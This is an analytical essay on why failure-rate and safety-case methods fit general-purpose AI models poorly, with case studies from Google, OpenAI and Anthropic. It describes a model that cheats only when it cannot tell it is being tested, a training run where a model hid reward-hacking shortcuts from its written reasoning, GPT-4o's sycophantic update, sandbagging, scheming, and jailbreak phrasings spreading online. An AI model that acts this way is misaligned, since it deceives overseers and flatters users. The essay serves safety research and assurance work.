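The frequencies of inputs can also change, because people look for requests that make a model fail. Suppose a certain wording always makes a model give dangerous instructions, and one request in a billion contains it. If someone posts the wording online and it then appears in one request in 100,000, this failure becomes 10,000 times as frequent, although the model hasn't changed. By contrast, a self-driving car's trouble recognizing stop signs behind branches doesn't cause branches to cover more signs.

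General-purpose models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. This is a smaller problem, because O in the failure formula from the first section can become the probability of a dangerous answer to request x, and testers can still estimate the total by sampling.

A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of real tasks but never on a task it identifies as a test, and it identifies 99% of tests. It then has an 86% chance of completing 1,500 test tasks without cheating. If it does, the binomial bound would put its cheating rate below 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate on real tasks. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

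Each kind of evidence discussed so far loses an assumption it depends on:

| Evidence | Assumption | Why it fails here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development process | Developers can list the conditions that the data and requirements must cover | The list has no end, because users keep finding new tasks |
| Testing | Test inputs are as frequent as in service, and the system treats them the same way | Users change what they ask, and the model may react to signs of a test |
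| Proof | Engineers can write the property as a formula | Nobody can define "harmful advice" as a constraint on text |
| Redundancy and monitors | A simpler check exists, or a second system fails on different inputs | Judging a long answer can be as hard as writing it, and language models share many errors |
| Service experience | Exposure is comparable and people notice failures | Conversations differ far more than miles do, and a user may believe a wrong answer |
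| Safety case | The claim covers a stated use | "Any use" leaves the argument without a boundary |

### Three faults with ordinary causes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognises the grader's test cases and returns the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to spot such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

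*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's full safety report about a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while open discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the unmentioned ones increased from 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it did mention.

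In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model. The mistake fits the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic fault, because it has a definite cause and a change to the training process removes it. It also corrupted the evidence, because anyone counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

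On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

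Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It began restoring the old version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

Two established practices might have caught this fault. The first is to trace each requirement to a test, as IEC 61508-3 demands. This would have shown that no test before release checked for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. The second is to test a model with a measure that its training does not reward. The trial with users measured thumbs-up ratings, which training now rewarded, so a model that had learned to collect approval was likely to pass. A second labeller with the same faulty instructions confirms the first one's mistakes in much the same way.

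At Anthropic, the faults were in the software that runs the finished model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025:

- *Routing*: From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
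- *Corrupted output*: A wrong setting on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into programs.
- *Compiler*: A fault in a compiler sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

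The compiler bug depended on details such as which operations had run just before, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. The fault was systematic, though it would have looked random to a user, and Anthropic removed it by changing the code.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Such bugs are also hard to see in an average score because they affect a small share of requests. If misrouting affects 0.8% of requests and lowers their chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, the average falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with 80% correct answers, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

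### What developers use in place of a failure rate

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, mostly assess what a model can do. They define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind has a framework for detecting when a model reaches one of these thresholds and planning protective measures in advance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies this approach to weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It also covers outside testing and deliberate underperformance in tests.

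Careless testing usually makes a stop-sign network look worse than it is, because the network has to do well to pass. In a threshold test, where a model stays below the dangerous level by doing badly, careless testing makes the model look safer than it is. Testers therefore have to try hard to get its best performance, with better instructions, extra tools and further training.

Developers also release models in stages. OpenAI tries updates on a small number of users, and Anthropic deploys first to small groups. Google initially limited Argon to security experts and selected partners, according to *Google Unveils a New AI Model but Is in No Hurry to Release It to the Public* (Ginzburg, 2026), on the Israeli news site ynet. Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before someone notices it, but early users may not ask the same questions as later users.

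### A safety case for hacking ability

A safety case can connect these pieces of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of four components, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence, so even a case for a general-purpose model has to specify where it holds. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create an unacceptable risk:

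1. Divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, describe who might attack, how, and what. For example, a model might enable someone without expertise to find weaknesses in a power grid as well as a junior security specialist could.
3. Choose exercises that represent this ability, such as finding a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Set a pass mark by measuring or estimating how people at each skill level perform.
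4. Show that the model stays below the mark even when testers do everything they can to help it.

The template makes each assumption visible, but several are hard to support. Conventional and novel attacks together cover every possibility only because "novel" includes any attack that nobody has foreseen. No test covers those attacks, so the argument relies on monitoring the model after release and on a plan to withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to shut a product down.

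In 2024, Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because they considered numerical limits impossible to evaluate reliably for frontier models. They treated each claim as true or false, without attaching a level of confidence. Good data on how much a model helps real attackers is scarce, because volunteers in an experiment may not have the same motivation or resources as those attackers. Above all, nobody can show that the list of possible attacks is complete. Goemans and colleagues thought at the time that a full safety case for a frontier model was not yet feasible.

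Parts of the template also no longer fit newer models. It described deliberate underperformance as hypothetical and very unlikely in the models of the time, but Google now assesses it. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill stops working as models improve. Argon can find and repair security flaws by itself, so a safety case for such a model would have to argue that safeguards prevent misuse, which is harder to test than a lack of skill.

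### Outside auditors

Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose exercises on which the model does badly. Outside checks could help. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

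Both deadlines were still ahead in early December, and the accord has no penalties for missing them. Awkwardly, the auditors are also due a month before the standards. An assessor of a braking system can check it against IEC 61508 and a stated integrity level, but until common standards exist, an auditor of a general-purpose model can mainly check whether the company followed its own rules. That would still be useful, since checking OpenAI's tests against its Model Spec could have revealed that a sycophancy test was missing.

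### Adapt the methods or limit the use?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier developers should adopt far more safety engineering practices. They object that in existing frontier safety cases, developers concentrate on the moment of release and call a model safe because tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. They propose that, from before training until the model is retired, developers keep a log of hazards, record what they did about each one, and assign someone to accept or reject the remaining risk. They also criticize the cyber template for citing evidence for its claim about novel attacks without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

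One proposal compares companies' capability thresholds with safety integrity levels (SILs) and suggests developing common standards for the thresholds. The comparison is only partly right, because a SIL specifies how often a protective function may fail, whereas a capability threshold specifies when protection is needed but not how well it must work.

The opposing position is that these methods mean little unless the model's use is bounded. The definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues quote requires "a given application in a given operating environment". They cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which additional training reduced scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates come from test scenarios, and nobody can convert them into rates in service without knowing how often similar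 situations arise and whether the model behaves the same way in them.

Another difficulty is that severity appears infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as Feakins and colleagues note. Frequency multiplied by severity is then infinite too, however much developers reduce the frequency. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the ALARP principle to address this, but ALARP compares the cost of a measure with the risk it removes, and an infinite severity would justify any cost.

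The case for adapting these methods to general-purpose models is stronger for development practices than for failure rates. Developers don't need to know what users will ask in order to trace rules to tests, review changes in combination, and keep the training signal separate from the final check. The faults at Google and OpenAI show that these practices matter. A failure rate, however, requires a defined range of uses, which a company building a product on the model can often specify.

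Suppose a pharmacy uses a model only to read drug names from scanned prescriptions. Each scan has a correct answer, and the pharmacy can collect a representative sample. If the model reads 1,500 independent scans without an error, the pharmacy can claim an error rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence. That claim holds only while the supplier keeps the model and the software that runs it unchanged. The pharmacy therefore needs notice of software changes as well as new models, because the bugs at Anthropic made answers worse without changing the weights.
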